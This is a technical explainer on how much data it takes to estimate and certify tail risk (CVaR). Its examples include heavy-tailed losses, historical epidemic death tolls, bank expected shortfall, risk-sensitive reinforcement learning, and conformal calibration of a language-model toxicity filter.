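The Pareto law is a standard model of heavy-tailed losses. In its simplest form, every loss is at least 1, and the probability that a loss exceeds x is x^(−a). A smaller shape parameter, a, makes the tail heavier and extreme losses more probable. Moments of order a and above are infinite, so the mean is finite only if a is above 1, and then equals a/(a−1). According to research that Agrawal and colleagues cite, the corresponding exponent is between 2 and 5 for stock returns and may be between 1 and 2 for daily exchange rates and for income and wealth.

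The worst fraction q of Pareto losses are those above q^(−1/a), and their average is a/(a−1) times that threshold. Multiplying by q and dividing by the mean gives the share of the mean that they supply:

share of the mean from the worst fraction q = q^(1−1/a)

For a = 2, the worst 1 in 1,000 losses supply about 3% of the mean. For a = 1.1, they supply about 53%.

About 37% of samples of 1,000 losses from each law contain none of that law's worst 1 in 1,000 losses. Missing these losses hardly matters for a = 2, where such samples average about 1.94 and the true mean is 2. For a = 1.1, such samples average only about 5.1, less than half the true mean of 11.

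Someone who draws one sample will most likely get an average below the true mean. With a = 1.1, half of all samples of 1,000 losses have an average below about 6. Even with a million losses, half the averages are below about 8.4. In large samples, the chance that the average falls below the true mean approaches 1/a, which is 91% here. The sample average is still unbiased, because in the remaining 9% of samples a few gigantic losses push it above the true mean, sometimes to many times its value.

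This slow improvement agrees with the moment rates. For a = 1.1, only moments of order below 1.1 are finite, so κ must be less than 0.1. Halving the guaranteed error then takes more than 2,048 times as much data.

### Deaths in epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) treats epidemics as a case of this problem. It collects estimated death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The average toll is 4.9 million, while the median is 76,000. The Black Death, at about 137.5 million, accounts for nearly two-fifths of the deaths, and without it the average would be about 3 million.

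A heavy-tailed model fitted to the epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, roughly a third of all those in the data, resembles a Pareto law with a shape of about 0.6, which would make the mean infinite. But no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. Capping deaths at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion gives a mean of 20.1 million for these large epidemics, compared with 13.9 million in the data, and raises the mean for all epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

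The ceiling affects the result even though no epidemic has come close to it. By the paper's formula, doubling the ceiling would raise the result from 20.1 million to about 26 million.

The evidence for such a heavy tail is weaker than their language suggests. The mean is infinite if their tail parameter exceeds 1. They estimate it at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so it is only about 1.2 standard errors above 1. They also repeated the fit on 10,000 copies of the data, changing each death toll at random by up to 20%, and consistently found a parameter above 1. This is a good check on errors in the historical figures, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few epidemics.

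Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 figures and found that a log-normal distribution fits them equally well. The logarithm of a log-normal variable follows a bell curve. The variable itself has a heavy tail, but its mean and all its other moments are finite. When Corral simulated 72 epidemics from the fitted log-normal, they showed the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite mean. A power law, the Pareto type of tail, adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, each with more than about 350,000 deaths. Even there, the estimated shape kept rising with the cut-off, as expected for log-normal data.

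I think this criticism is right that the data don't show a power-law tail, but it doesn't show that the sample average is accurate. Corral's fitted parameters imply a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, or about 11 million if we exclude outcomes above the world population. Both are further from the observed average of 4.9 million than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million is. These figures are very rough because they treat 2,500 years of epidemics as independent draws from one distribution, despite huge changes in population and medicine. Still, the observed average seems too low under both models. How much too low depends on the tail beyond the Black Death, where none of the 72 epidemics falls.

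## How much harder is it to estimate the average of the worst outcomes?

CVaR averages only the worst 1−β of outcomes, so a sample of n observations has about n(1−β) in the tail. At β = 0.99, that is one in every 100. CVaR can need much less or much more than 100 times as much data as the mean, depending on how the losses vary within the tail.

### The sample estimate and its error

The usual estimate sorts the losses and averages the worst n(1−β) of them. *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat, 2023) gives a standard version. It takes the loss at position nβ in the sorted list (rounded up) as the VaR, adds up all the losses at or above it, and divides by n(1−β). With 1,000 losses and β = 0.99, this adds up eleven losses, from the 990th to the 1,000th, but divides by ten. The result is slightly too high unless the 990th loss is zero. Applying the Rockafellar-Uryasev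 formula from the first section to the sample avoids this by averaging exactly ten losses. The difference between the two estimates disappears as n grows.

In large samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

Var((loss − VaR)₊) / (n(1−β)²)

To see why, suppose we knew the true VaR and used it as the threshold c in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. The estimate would be c plus 1/(1−β) times the average excess over c. Only the average excess would change from sample to sample, and multiplying it by 1/(1−β) multiplies its variance by 1/(1−β)². In practice we also have to estimate the threshold, but a small error in it barely changes the result because the formula reaches its minimum at the true VaR. This argument requires the losses to have finite variance and the minimum to occur at a single threshold.

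The sample estimate also tends to be too low. The true CVaR is the minimum of an expected value over all thresholds, and the true VaR is a threshold that attains it. The estimate uses the threshold that minimizes the sample average instead, so it is never higher than the sample average at the true VaR, which equals the true CVaR on average. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) prove that the average shortfall is at most of order B/√(n(1−β)) for losses between 0 and B, and that it can be that large when losses are always either 0 or B.

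For example, suppose a system fails in exactly 1% of cases, with a loss of 1 each time. Its 99% CVaR is 1, but estimates from samples of 1,000 average only about 0.88. Samples with fewer than ten failures give an estimate below 1, and samples with more than ten can't offset them because the estimate never exceeds 1.

### Two tails with different prices

Exponential losses with a mean of 1 exceed x with probability e^(−x). At β = 0.99, the VaR is ln 100, or about 4.6. Losses that pass any given threshold exceed it by an average of 1, so the CVaR is about 5.6.

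The excess over VaR is zero 99% of the time, and the rest of the time its square averages 2. Its variance is 0.02 − 0.0001 = 0.0199, and dividing by (0.01)² gives 199. For a general confidence level β, the result is 2/(1−β) − 1. A single exponential loss has a variance of 1, so estimating the CVaR to within a given absolute error takes 199 times as much data as estimating the mean. But the CVaR is 5.6 times the mean, so estimating it to within the same percentage error takes only 199/5.6², or about 6.3, times as much.

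The system from the first section has a loss of 1 with probability 0.005 and otherwise none, so its VaR is 0 and its CVaR is 0.5. The variance of the loss is 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975, and dividing by (0.01)² gives the CVaR estimate a variance of 49.75 per observation. A fair coin that scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails also has a mean of 0.5, but its variance is 0.25 per toss. Estimating the system's CVaR as precisely as the coin's mean therefore takes 199 times as many observations.

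| Quantity | True value | n × variance of the estimate | Observations for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of exponential losses | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 99% CVaR of exponential losses | 5.6 | 199 | 630 |
| Mean of a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 99% CVaR of a failure with probability 0.005 | 0.5 | 49.75 | 19,900 |

Only about six of the 630 exponential losses come from the worst 1%, but six are enough because every loss in the tail is at least 4.6 and most are not much larger. In the other case, half the losses in the tail are 0 and half are 1. The VaR is 0 and adds nothing to the CVaR, so the estimate depends entirely on counting failures, and getting the error down to 10% takes about 100 failures.

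As the first section noted, this system's estimated CVaR is 100 times its estimated mean, so estimating the mean to within 10% also takes 19,900 requests. Both estimates need that many only because failures are rare.

The gap widens further into the tail. At β = 0.999, estimating the CVaR of exponential losses takes about 32 times as much data as estimating their mean to the same percentage error. For a failure with probability 0.0005, which again has a CVaR of 0.5, it takes 1,999 times as much data as for the coin.

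### What no method can avoid

Among losses with a known maximum, the rare failure is close to the hardest case to estimate. Comparing two systems whose losses are always 0 or 1 shows how much data any method needs. The first fails with probability (1−β)/2, so its CVaR is 0.5. The second fails slightly more often, with probability (1−β)(1/2 + ε), so its CVaR is 0.5 + ε.

Over n requests, the two systems' expected numbers of failures differ by nε(1−β), while each count typically varies by about √(n(1−β)/2). The difference exceeds this variation only when n is above 1/(2(1−β)ε²). With β = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the failure rates are 0.5% and 0.6%, and n has to be above 5,000. Reliably telling the systems apart takes several times that many requests.

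Levy and colleagues prove a formal version of this limit for optimisation, where the aim is to find the setting with the lowest CVaR. For losses between 0 and 1 and any small enough ε, every algorithm faces some problem on which it needs at least a constant times the following number of observations to get within ε of the best CVaR on average:

1 / ((1−β)ε²)

The proof also uses two distributions, each a slightly altered version of a system that fails with probability 1−β. The setting that suits one distribution does badly on the other. An algorithm that reliably chose a good setting would therefore also identify which distribution had produced the data, which is impossible with too few observations. The limit applies even when there is only one number to adjust and each observation shows the loss under every possible setting.

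Estimating an ordinary average of bounded losses to within ε takes about 1/ε² observations. Estimating the average of the worst 1−β of outcomes takes, in the worst case, 1/(1−β) times as many, or 100 times as many at β = 0.99. The simple sample estimate achieves this rate for a fixed system. If losses are capped at 1, the excess over VaR is at most 1 and is above zero at most 1−β of the time, so its variance is at most 1−β. The estimate divides the average excess by 1−β, which divides the variance by (1−β)² and leaves at most 1/(1−β) per observation.

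For optimisation, Levy and colleagues compare their guarantee with earlier ones, including one that grows as 1/(1−β)², or 10,000 at β = 0.99. Theirs grows only as 1/(1−β), or 100, apart from logarithmic factors. The extra factor of 100 in the older guarantee therefore came from the method and its analysis rather than from the scarcity of tail data.

When losses have no upper limit, the second factor of 1/(1−β) can be unavoidable. If losses are capped at 1, the tail contributes at most 1−β to the average squared loss. But if we know only that the average squared loss is at most M, the tail could account for all of it. The rate from Mulumudi and colleagues in the previous section then implies that we need on the order of M/((1−β)²ε²) samples, and the hidden-event argument there shows why a better method can't remove the second factor.

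Mulumudi and colleagues also show that heavy tails can make decisions unstable. Even when one option clearly has the lowest true CVaR, a single extreme observation can make another option look best. The probability of this falls as n grows, but only as a power of n.

### When the tail is cheap

Estimating a tail average (CVaR) can take less data than estimating the mean. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The worst 1% all lie between 0.99 and 1, so any two observations from the tail differ by at most 0.01. The variance formula gives about 0.0033/n for the CVaR, compared with 0.083/n for the mean, so the CVaR needs about 1/25 as much data for the same absolute error.

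Levy and colleagues have a more general result of this kind, though it covers only the bias of the sample estimate. They assume that quantiles change at a limited rate, so a small increase in β can raise the VaR only a little. The bias then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the bound on it doesn't depend on the tail fraction. For CVaR, the quantiles need to behave this way only near β. The assumption rules out a jump from 0 to 1 at β, like the one that made the system that fails exactly 1% of the time so hard to estimate.

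In experiments with image classifiers, the bias was negligible even when the algorithm estimated the tail from batches of only ten images. This is encouraging for training, where a loss usually measures on a continuous scale how wrong a prediction is. The result is less relevant to a failure that either happens or doesn't.

*The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026), a preprint about trading systems, finds a similar split when comparing strategies by how they did in the worst stretches of history. For the worst quarter of history, its stated rates imply that estimates of the tail are about 1.4 times as noisy as estimates of the average if risks vary smoothly, and up to 4 times as noisy if one rare market regime dominates. The data needed for a given precision grows with the square of the noise, so the tail needs about 2 times as much data in the first case and up to 16 times as much in the second.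 The market series that Li tested were near the upper end of this range. Li attributes this to short stretches of history being noisy measures of the underlying conditions.

### Six bad days a year

Banks that use their own risk models face this problem. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, has replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% CVaR, which it calls expected shortfall, as the main measure of these banks' market risk. A year has about 250 trading days, so the worst 2.5% is about six days.

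The accuracy of an estimate from six days again depends on the shape of the tail. If daily losses follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the variance formula gives a typical error of about 9% from one year of data. If losses beyond the VaR instead follow a Pareto law with shape 3, which is within the range of 2 to 5 reported for stock returns, the typical error is about 27%. Reducing the error to 5% would take about three years of data in the normal case and 28 years in the Pareto case. Both figures assume that the days are independent, but bad days in markets tend to cluster, so the real requirements are probably higher.

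The change of measure may have made the estimates noisier. With one year of normally distributed losses, the old 99% VaR has a typical error of about 10%, slightly larger than the new measure's. With the Pareto tail, its typical error is about 21%, smaller than the new measure's. For Pareto tails in general, the new measure is noisier whenever the shape parameter is below 6. That isn't a decisive argument for VaR, because VaR still ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold.

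These calculations use a formula derived for large samples, but there are only six tail observations. Dowd and Cotter (2007), in *Evaluating the Precision of Estimators of Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, used simulations to study how such estimates are distributed. They concluded that the common practice of assuming normally distributed errors might be unreliable at typical sample sizes.

Danielsson and Zhou were more pessimistic in *Why Risk Is So Hard to Measure* (2015), finding that estimates of VaR and expected shortfall need about 50 years of daily data to behave as large-sample theory predicts. That is about 12,500 trading days, with just over 300 in the worst 2.5%. A bank using a record that long would have to assume that markets 50 years ago are a fair guide to markets now.

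### Successive decisions

So far each loss has been a single draw, but controlling a robot or planning medical treatment involves a series of decisions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions to take, define the tail of the result in two ways.

Static CVaR is the average total loss over the worst 1−β of runs. Each run provides one observation, so for a fixed way of acting, the earlier results apply with n as the number of runs. Thoppe and colleagues consider endless runs in which later losses count for less. They stop each run after a fixed number of steps, restart, and apply the sample estimate to the totals.

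Iterated CVaR applies the tail average at every step. It averages over the worst 1−β of possible next states, then over the worst 1−β of what can follow from each of those, and so on. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) describes this as the more cautious definition. Static CVaR may allow a system to enter a catastrophic state as long as the risk of the total outcome stays acceptable, while iterated CVaR penalises the danger at each step.

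This caution can require much more data, because taking a tail of a tail multiplies small probabilities. A run of five steps has four moves between states. If the definition considers the worst 10% at each move, the result can depend on a path with a probability of only 1 in 10,000. If it considers the worst 1%, that probability can be 1 in 100 million.

Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, show that this cost can be unavoidable for an algorithm that learns from complete runs. With H steps in a run and A possible actions, they give a lower bound on the number of runs for some problems of order:

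A / ((1−β)^(H−1) ε²)

In one hard example, a chain of states leads to a final choice between actions, but at each link the system usually leaves the chain for a safe state. The algorithm therefore rarely reaches the final choice and needs a lot of data to learn about it. Iterated CVaR still gives that choice great weight, because at each link it emphasizes the worse outcome, which is staying in the chain.

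The amount of data needed doesn't always grow this fast. Du and colleagues prove a guarantee for their algorithm in which the exponential factor never exceeds 1/w, where w is the smallest probability of reaching any state that the system can reach. If every such state comes up in at least 1% of runs, whatever the algorithm does, the factor is at most 100 for runs of any length.

Two later papers keep the iterated definition but assume a simulator that can run any action from any state. They also discount the future, so each step counts γ times as much as the one before. This gives an effective horizon of h = 1/(1−γ) steps.

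| Paper | Source of data | Lower bound grows with the tail fraction as |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Complete runs of H steps | 1/(1−β)^(H−1) |
| Deng and colleagues | Simulator that starts anywhere | 1/(1−β) |
| Mortensen and Talebi | Simulator that starts anywhere | 1/(1−β)², as claimed |

Deng and colleagues present their bounds as tighter than the 2022 ones, since they grow only as a power of the horizon. But much of the difference comes from the simulator, which lets someone start a trial in the rare state instead of waiting for a one-in-a-million path to lead there. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that the exponential data requirement comes from the difficulty of reaching rare states.

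Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, claim that 1/(1−β)² is the correct dependence. Their lower bound grows with the horizon as h², while the 2025 bound grows as h⁴, so neither is always larger. Ignoring constants, the two are about equal when the horizon is ten steps and the tail is the worst 1%.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the results for a single step. Suppose the simulator provides N next states for each state-action pair. Future losses add up to at most h, so a bound like the one for single losses limits the error in each one-step CVaR to order h/√((1−β)N). With discounting, these errors grow by a factor of at most h as they accumulate over the steps. Choosing actions from the resulting estimates can multiply the error by a further factor of at most about 2h. These factors depend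 on the horizon but not on the tail fraction, so the number of samples needed grows no faster than 1/(1−β), apart from logarithms.

If the requirement grew as 1/(1−β)², it would exceed this sufficient number for a fixed horizon and a very small tail fraction. The theorem could still hold if its unspecified constants depend on the tail fraction, which its wording seems to allow, but then it wouldn't establish the dependence that Mortensen and Talebi claim. The 2025 lower bound is consistent with the sufficient number. So with a simulator, the number of samples needed for iterated CVaR seems to include the same factor of 1/(1−β) as for a single decision.

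The number of samples needed also stops rising as 1−β shrinks if every possible move has at least some minimum probability. Once 1−β is below that minimum, CVaR is the worst outcome, and learning which outcomes are possible requires seeing each of them only once. Deng and colleagues show that the number of samples needed is then proportional to the number of state-action pairs divided by the smallest probability of any possible move.

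Someone who doesn't know that smallest probability can't tell when to stop sampling. Mortensen and Talebi use the identical-records argument from the first section to prove that no fixed number of samples is enough for the worst-case measure in general. Du and colleagues leave the question of when to stop for future work, noting that it is hard to tell a state that is hard to reach from one that doesn't exist.

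## How do calibration procedures guarantee tail risk from limited data?

If a system has an adjustable setting λ, its developer can use it to make the system more cautious until the available data support a guarantee. With little data, the system may end up too cautious to be useful. The amount of data needed to avoid this depends on what is guaranteed and, to a surprising degree, on which formula the developer uses.

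### The imaginary worst case

The first section introduced conformal risk control, which limits the expected loss on the next case. It picks the least cautious λ that satisfies:

(B + sum of the n calibration losses at λ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If no λ satisfies the condition, the procedure falls back on the most cautious setting.

To see why the procedure adds the imaginary loss B, suppose that α is 0.1 and that the system fails on each prompt, with a loss of 1, when λ exceeds that prompt's breaking point. An average loss of 0.1 over ten prompts means one failure, so without the imaginary loss, a developer would raise λ to just below the second-lowest of the ten breaking points. The system then fails on the next prompt if that prompt has one of the two lowest breaking points among all eleven, which has a probability of 2/11, or 18%. That is nearly twice the target, because the developer fitted λ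 to the same ten prompts used to test it.

If the imaginary case counts as a failure, one failure in ten becomes (1 + 1)/11 = 0.18, so the procedure has to keep λ below the lowest breaking point. The chance of failing on the next prompt is then 1/11, or 9%.

The general proof, from Angelopoulos and colleagues, is short:

1. Suppose we also knew the losses on the next case. We could then pick the least cautious λ at which all n + 1 losses average at most α.
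2. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that λ is at most α.
3. We don't know its loss, so we put B in its place. No loss exceeds B, so the λ we pick is at least as cautious as the one in step 1.
4. More caution never raises a loss, so the expected loss at our λ is at most α too.

The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the loss distribution. The cases don't have to be independent, as long as every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely.

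In large samples the imaginary case has little effect. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n+1) if the cases are independent, losses are never negative and each λ has zero probability of being a breaking point. For B = 1 and 1,000 cases, the expected loss is at most 0.002 below the target.

Better methods can recover some of the performance lost with small samples. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) calculate how much of the permitted risk the standard rule leaves unused, then use it to choose a less cautious setting with the same guarantee. They tested this on an image classifier that lists several possible labels for each picture, using 50 calibration cases and a risk target of 15%. The standard rule was already close to the target, with an average risk of 14.21%, but the new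 method raised the risk to 14.95% and shortened the average list from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

### From expected loss to CVaR

Yeh and colleagues extend the rule to CVaR with the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. They fix a trial threshold c and replace each loss with:

c + (loss − c)₊ / (1 − β)

The procedure transforms B in the same way and then applies conformal risk control to the transformed losses. Their expected value is an upper bound on CVaR for any c, as the first section noted. Like the original losses, the transformed losses can't increase with more caution, so the proof for conformal risk control still applies.

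The developer has to choose c without looking at the calibration data. Yeh and colleagues recommend trying several values on separate data, such as the training set, and keeping the one that allows the least cautious λ. A poor choice makes the system more cautious than necessary but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

To find the smallest useful sample, suppose that B = 1, α = 0.1 and every observed loss is 0. For expected loss, the condition is 1/(n+1) ≤ 0.1, so nine cases are enough. For CVaR at β = 0.99 with c = 0, the zeros stay at zero, but the imaginary loss becomes 1/0.01 = 100. The condition becomes 100/(n+1) ≤ 0.1, so 999 cases are needed. No other c does better, since any other value turns the zeros into positive losses.

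Even with 998 cases and no losses, the procedure falls back on the most cautious setting, which for a toxicity filter means declining every request.

Yeh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting the ceiling B depend on λ. Suppose λ scales a trader's positions, so that the largest possible loss is λ. After 99 cases without a loss, the condition is 100λ/100 ≤ 0.1, so the trader can operate at a tenth of full size and expand as more data come in. This doesn't help with a filter if a single bad answer can do full harm at every setting that lets any answers through.

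Conformal methods can also control other tail measures. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) does this for spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of quantiles and include CVaR.

### Why 999 cases are not enough for confidence

A developer who wants 95% confidence in the system they deploy needs about 3,000 clean cases. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* proves that no deterministic distribution-free procedure can do better.

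The proof generalises the comparison of identical records from the first section. A system that causes a loss of 1 with probability just above α(1−β), and otherwise none, has a CVaR just above α. It produces n clean cases with a probability of almost (1 − α(1−β))ⁿ. A procedure that certifies such a record is wrong that often, so this probability must be at most δ, which gives:

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − α(1−β))) ≈ ln(1/δ) / (α(1−β))

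For α = 0.1, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, at least 2,995 cases are needed, which is the zero-event bound for an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If none of them has a loss, that many cases are also enough, because when losses can't exceed 1, CVaR is at most the probability of any loss divided by 1−β.

Conformal risk control can act on 999 cases because its guarantee averages over calibration samples. Suppose again that every prompt has a breaking point. With 999 calibration prompts, the procedure sets λ just below the lowest breaking point. The true failure rate at that λ averages 1 in 1,000 over all the samples we might have drawn, which corresponds to a CVaR of 0.1. But the true CVaR exceeds 0.1 in 37% of samples, 0.2 in 14% and 0.3 in 5%.

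999 clean cases provide only about 63% confidence that CVaR is at or below the target. Reaching 95% confidence takes about three times as many clean cases (a factor of ln 20).

A stricter target can turn the average guarantee into a high-probability one. If the true CVaR averages at most 0.005 across samples, it can exceed 0.1 in at most 5% of them. But a target of 0.005 takes 19,999 clean cases, so a method designed for high-probability guarantees is much better.

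This limit also applied to the experimental-design paper, which studies how to choose experiments that distinguish between competing models, such as well tests that show how faults divide an oil reservoir. Each independent case is one possible state of the unknown geology. One benchmark had only 40 calibration states per model. At 95% confidence, seeing no problem in 40 states only rules out problems that affect more than about 7% of states, so it can't put a useful limit on the average loss in the worst 5%. The paper therefore treats that benchmark as a comparison between experiments. It used 10,000 calibration states per model in a study of methane oxidation, where it did certify tail risk.

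### Choosing an upper confidence bound

Risk-controlling prediction sets, described in the first section, need an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting. For CVaR, one way to get it is to fix c in advance and bound the average of the transformed losses. The Bernoulli–KL bound, used in the experimental-design paper, does this by treating losses between 0 and 1 like the results of biased coin flips. After n losses of 0, the bound on CVaR is about ln(1/δ)/(n(1−β)), which falls to a target of 0.1 at 2,995 cases, the theoretical minimum.

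This approach assumes that risk moves in one direction as λ changes. Learn Then Test, a framework that Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues introduced in 2021, drops that assumption. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α, and it allows only the settings where it can reject that hypothesis. When many settings are tested, an unsafe one is more likely to pass by luck, so each test has to be stricter. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of settings. With 100 settings, the minimum rises from about 3,000 clean cases to about 7,600. Even 10,000 settings would raise it only to about 12,200.

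*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) takes a broader approach and bounds the whole distribution of losses at once. The same bound then works for VaR, CVaR and any other weighted average of quantiles. One way to construct it is with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. This guarantees, with probability at least 1−δ, that the fraction of losses at or below any given level differs between the sample and the true distribution by at most:

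√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For n = 6,000 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.0175. We therefore have to allow for an extra 1.75% of outcomes having the largest possible loss, even if the sample contains no such outcome. In a 90% CVaR, these hypothetical outcomes replace the mildest 1.75% of outcomes in the worst 10%. If those mild losses are close to 0 and the largest possible loss is 1, the replacement adds 0.0175/0.1, or about 0.175, to the bound. If the mild losses are around 0.2, it adds about 0.14.

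After 6,000 clean cases, the DKW bound on the 90% CVaR is 0.175, while the Bernoulli–KL bound is only 0.005. The DKW bound is so much looser because it applies the same margin to the whole distribution, and a margin wide enough for the middle is far too wide for the tail. With 6,000 cases, the typical error in a sample fraction is about 0.0065 when the true fraction is one half, but only about 0.0004 when it is 1 in 1,000.

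The Berk-Jones statistic provides a better envelope, which narrows towards the ends of the distribution because it uses the exact probability distribution of each sorted loss's position. *Quantile Risk Control* also introduces a truncated version that concentrates on the upper tail for controlling CVaR. But Chen and colleagues point out in the toxicity-filter paper that the standard DKW and Berk-Jones envelopes are wider than any single risk measure requires, because they must hold for all risk measures at once.

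This table compares the numbers of clean cases needed for a target of α = 0.1 when the largest possible loss is 1. The high-probability methods use δ = 0.05.

| Method | Risk measure | Type of guarantee | Clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss | On average over samples | 9 |
| Conformal risk control with fixed c | 99% CVaR | On average over samples | 999 |
| Bernoulli–KL bound with fixed c | 99% CVaR | 95% confidence | 2,995 |
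| The same bound with a correction for 100 settings | 99% CVaR | 95% confidence | about 7,600 |
| DKW envelope | 99% CVaR | 95% confidence | about 1.8 million |

The DKW inequality requires 1.8 million cases, but the rarity of tail events accounts for only 2,995 of them. The rest are needed because the inequality's requirement grows with the square of 1/(α(1−β)).

### The toxicity-filter experiment

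Chen and colleagues propose a narrower bound based on L-statistics, which are weighted sums of sorted observations. The usual CVaR estimate is an L-statistic because it averages the largest losses. In large samples its error roughly follows a normal distribution, so the 95% upper confidence bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. The standard error comes from the variance formula in the previous section. With 6,000 cases, β = 0.9 and losses between 0 and 1, the bound is at most about 0.064 above the estimate.

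They tested the method on the filter described in the first section. They drew 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection for testing toxic output, and had the language model Llama 2 7B write 40 responses to each. After removing low-quality and repetitive responses, they kept at most 32 per prompt. They calibrated on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 and β at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

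The "human" ratings of the responses came from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, not from people. The machine scores came from versions of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on biased data. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was between 0.57 and 0.78.

The L-statistic, DKW and Berk-Jones methods all kept the average realised CVaR at or below the target. The L-statistic method came closest to the target and needed the fewest attempts to produce an acceptable response. Its advantage grew with β, as the DKW and Berk-Jones bounds became more conservative. Sampling also took fewer attempts when the machine scores agreed better with the "human" ones.

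This is good evidence that the L-statistic bound is less wasteful, but the experiment didn't test it with scarce data. At β = 0.9, 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts are in the tail, and toxic responses were common. To find reasonable targets, the researchers removed the worst outcomes and recalculated CVaR, which was still about 0.36 without the worst 10% and about 0.14 without the worst 20%. They ran the L-statistic and DKW methods only 15 times each and reported averages. If a method fails in 5% of calibrations, we would expect less than one failure in 15 runs, so we can't tell from these results whether the 95% confidence level is accurate.

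The same experiment would also be expensive with real raters, because calibration requires a rating for every response in a prompt's candidate set. For 6,000 prompts, that could mean up to 192,000 ratings, even with one rater per response.

### When the sample contains no failures

The L-statistic bound has the weakness of asymptotic bounds described in the first section. If every loss in the sample is 0, the bound is also 0, so two cases with zero loss would be enough to certify any positive target.

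Consider a system that causes a loss of 1 slightly more often than once in 1,000 cases, which puts its 99% CVaR just above 0.1. The method should certify it for a target of 0.1 at most 5% of the time:

| Calibration cases | Failures the method tolerates | Chance of certifying the unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 6,000 | 3 | 15% |
| 60,000 | 48 | 6.5% |

The method's theorem doesn't cover this system because it assumes a continuous, strictly increasing loss distribution, but an almost identical system would satisfy that assumption and have nearly the same error rates. We could construct one by spreading the zeros over a tiny interval just above 0 and giving every loss in between a minute probability. The theorem would then guarantee that the error rate eventually falls to 5%, but it gives no sample size at which this happens.

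The approximation probably worked reasonably well in the toxicity experiment. For an all-or-nothing loss at β = 0.9 and a target of 0.15, a system that just met the target would fail in 1.5% of cases, or about 90 times in 6,000. Someone who wants to control much rarer failures should use a bound that holds at their sample size.

### What the extra caution costs

Even with a good bound, a small sample forces the system to be safer than the target requires. For an all-or-nothing loss of 1, a target of 0.1 on 99% CVaR permits one failure in 1,000 cases. The number of failures that a setting may have in the calibration data is:

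| Calibration cases | Failures at exactly the permitted rate | Failures allowed by conformal risk control | Failures allowed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 | No setting passes |
| 3,000 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99 | 83 |

To be 95% confident that a filter fails at most 0.1% of the time, a developer with 10,000 cases has to choose one strict enough to fail on only four of them, which is 60% below the permitted rate. With 100,000 cases, the filter's failure rate only has to be 17% below the permitted rate.

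A stricter filter rejects more responses, so the system has to try again more often. If a fraction a of the responses to a prompt pass the filter, finding one takes 1/a attempts on average. Chen and colleagues average this number over prompts, which gives difficult prompts a lot of weight. Suppose half the responses pass for 99 prompts out of 100, but only 1 in 1,000 passes for the remaining prompt. The average is then about 12 attempts, although the other 99 prompts need only two each on average.

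In practice, a system would probably decline to answer after some number of attempts. This saves computation but makes the system less useful, and the people it refuses will often have asked something harmless that is close to a sensitive subject. Chen and colleagues note that if the system never declines, the computation it needs could grow without limit as the target approaches zero.

A better scorer can remove toxic responses while rejecting fewer good ones, without any further observations of rare failures.

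### Training the model to meet the limit

Developers usually train a model first and calibrate it afterwards, so the model never learns to perform well under the limit. Yeh and colleagues combine the two steps in a method they call conformal risk training. They split each small batch of training data in half, use one half to choose λ, and measure the model's performance at that λ on the other half. They then adjust the model to improve this performance. The final guarantee is valid because they calibrate the finished model on fresh data.

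The first test used a model that marks tumours in images of the gut, and limited the average share of tumour pixels that the model missed. With a limit of 1%, ordinary calibration kept the misses under control but led the model to mark up to 80% of healthy pixels as tumour. Conformal risk training reduced these false alarms by 23–42% on average, depending on the limit, and still kept the misses under control.

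In a second experiment, which used CVaR, a battery operator predicts electricity prices for the next 24 hours and decides when to buy and sell power, and λ scales all the trades. Compared with calibration alone, conformal risk training improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6%. Training the model to make better trades without including the risk limit didn't help.

The battery results also show that protecting against a smaller tail can sharply reduce profit. With a CVaR limit of 2, the average result, which is mostly profit, was 8.6 at β = 0.9, 4.3 at β = 0.95 and 1.8 at β = 0.99. The best c was 0 for the first two levels, which suggests that the battery lost money on fewer than about 5% of days. Halving the tail fraction then averages the same losses over half as many outcomes, which doubles CVaR, so the operator has to trade at half the size to stay within the limit.

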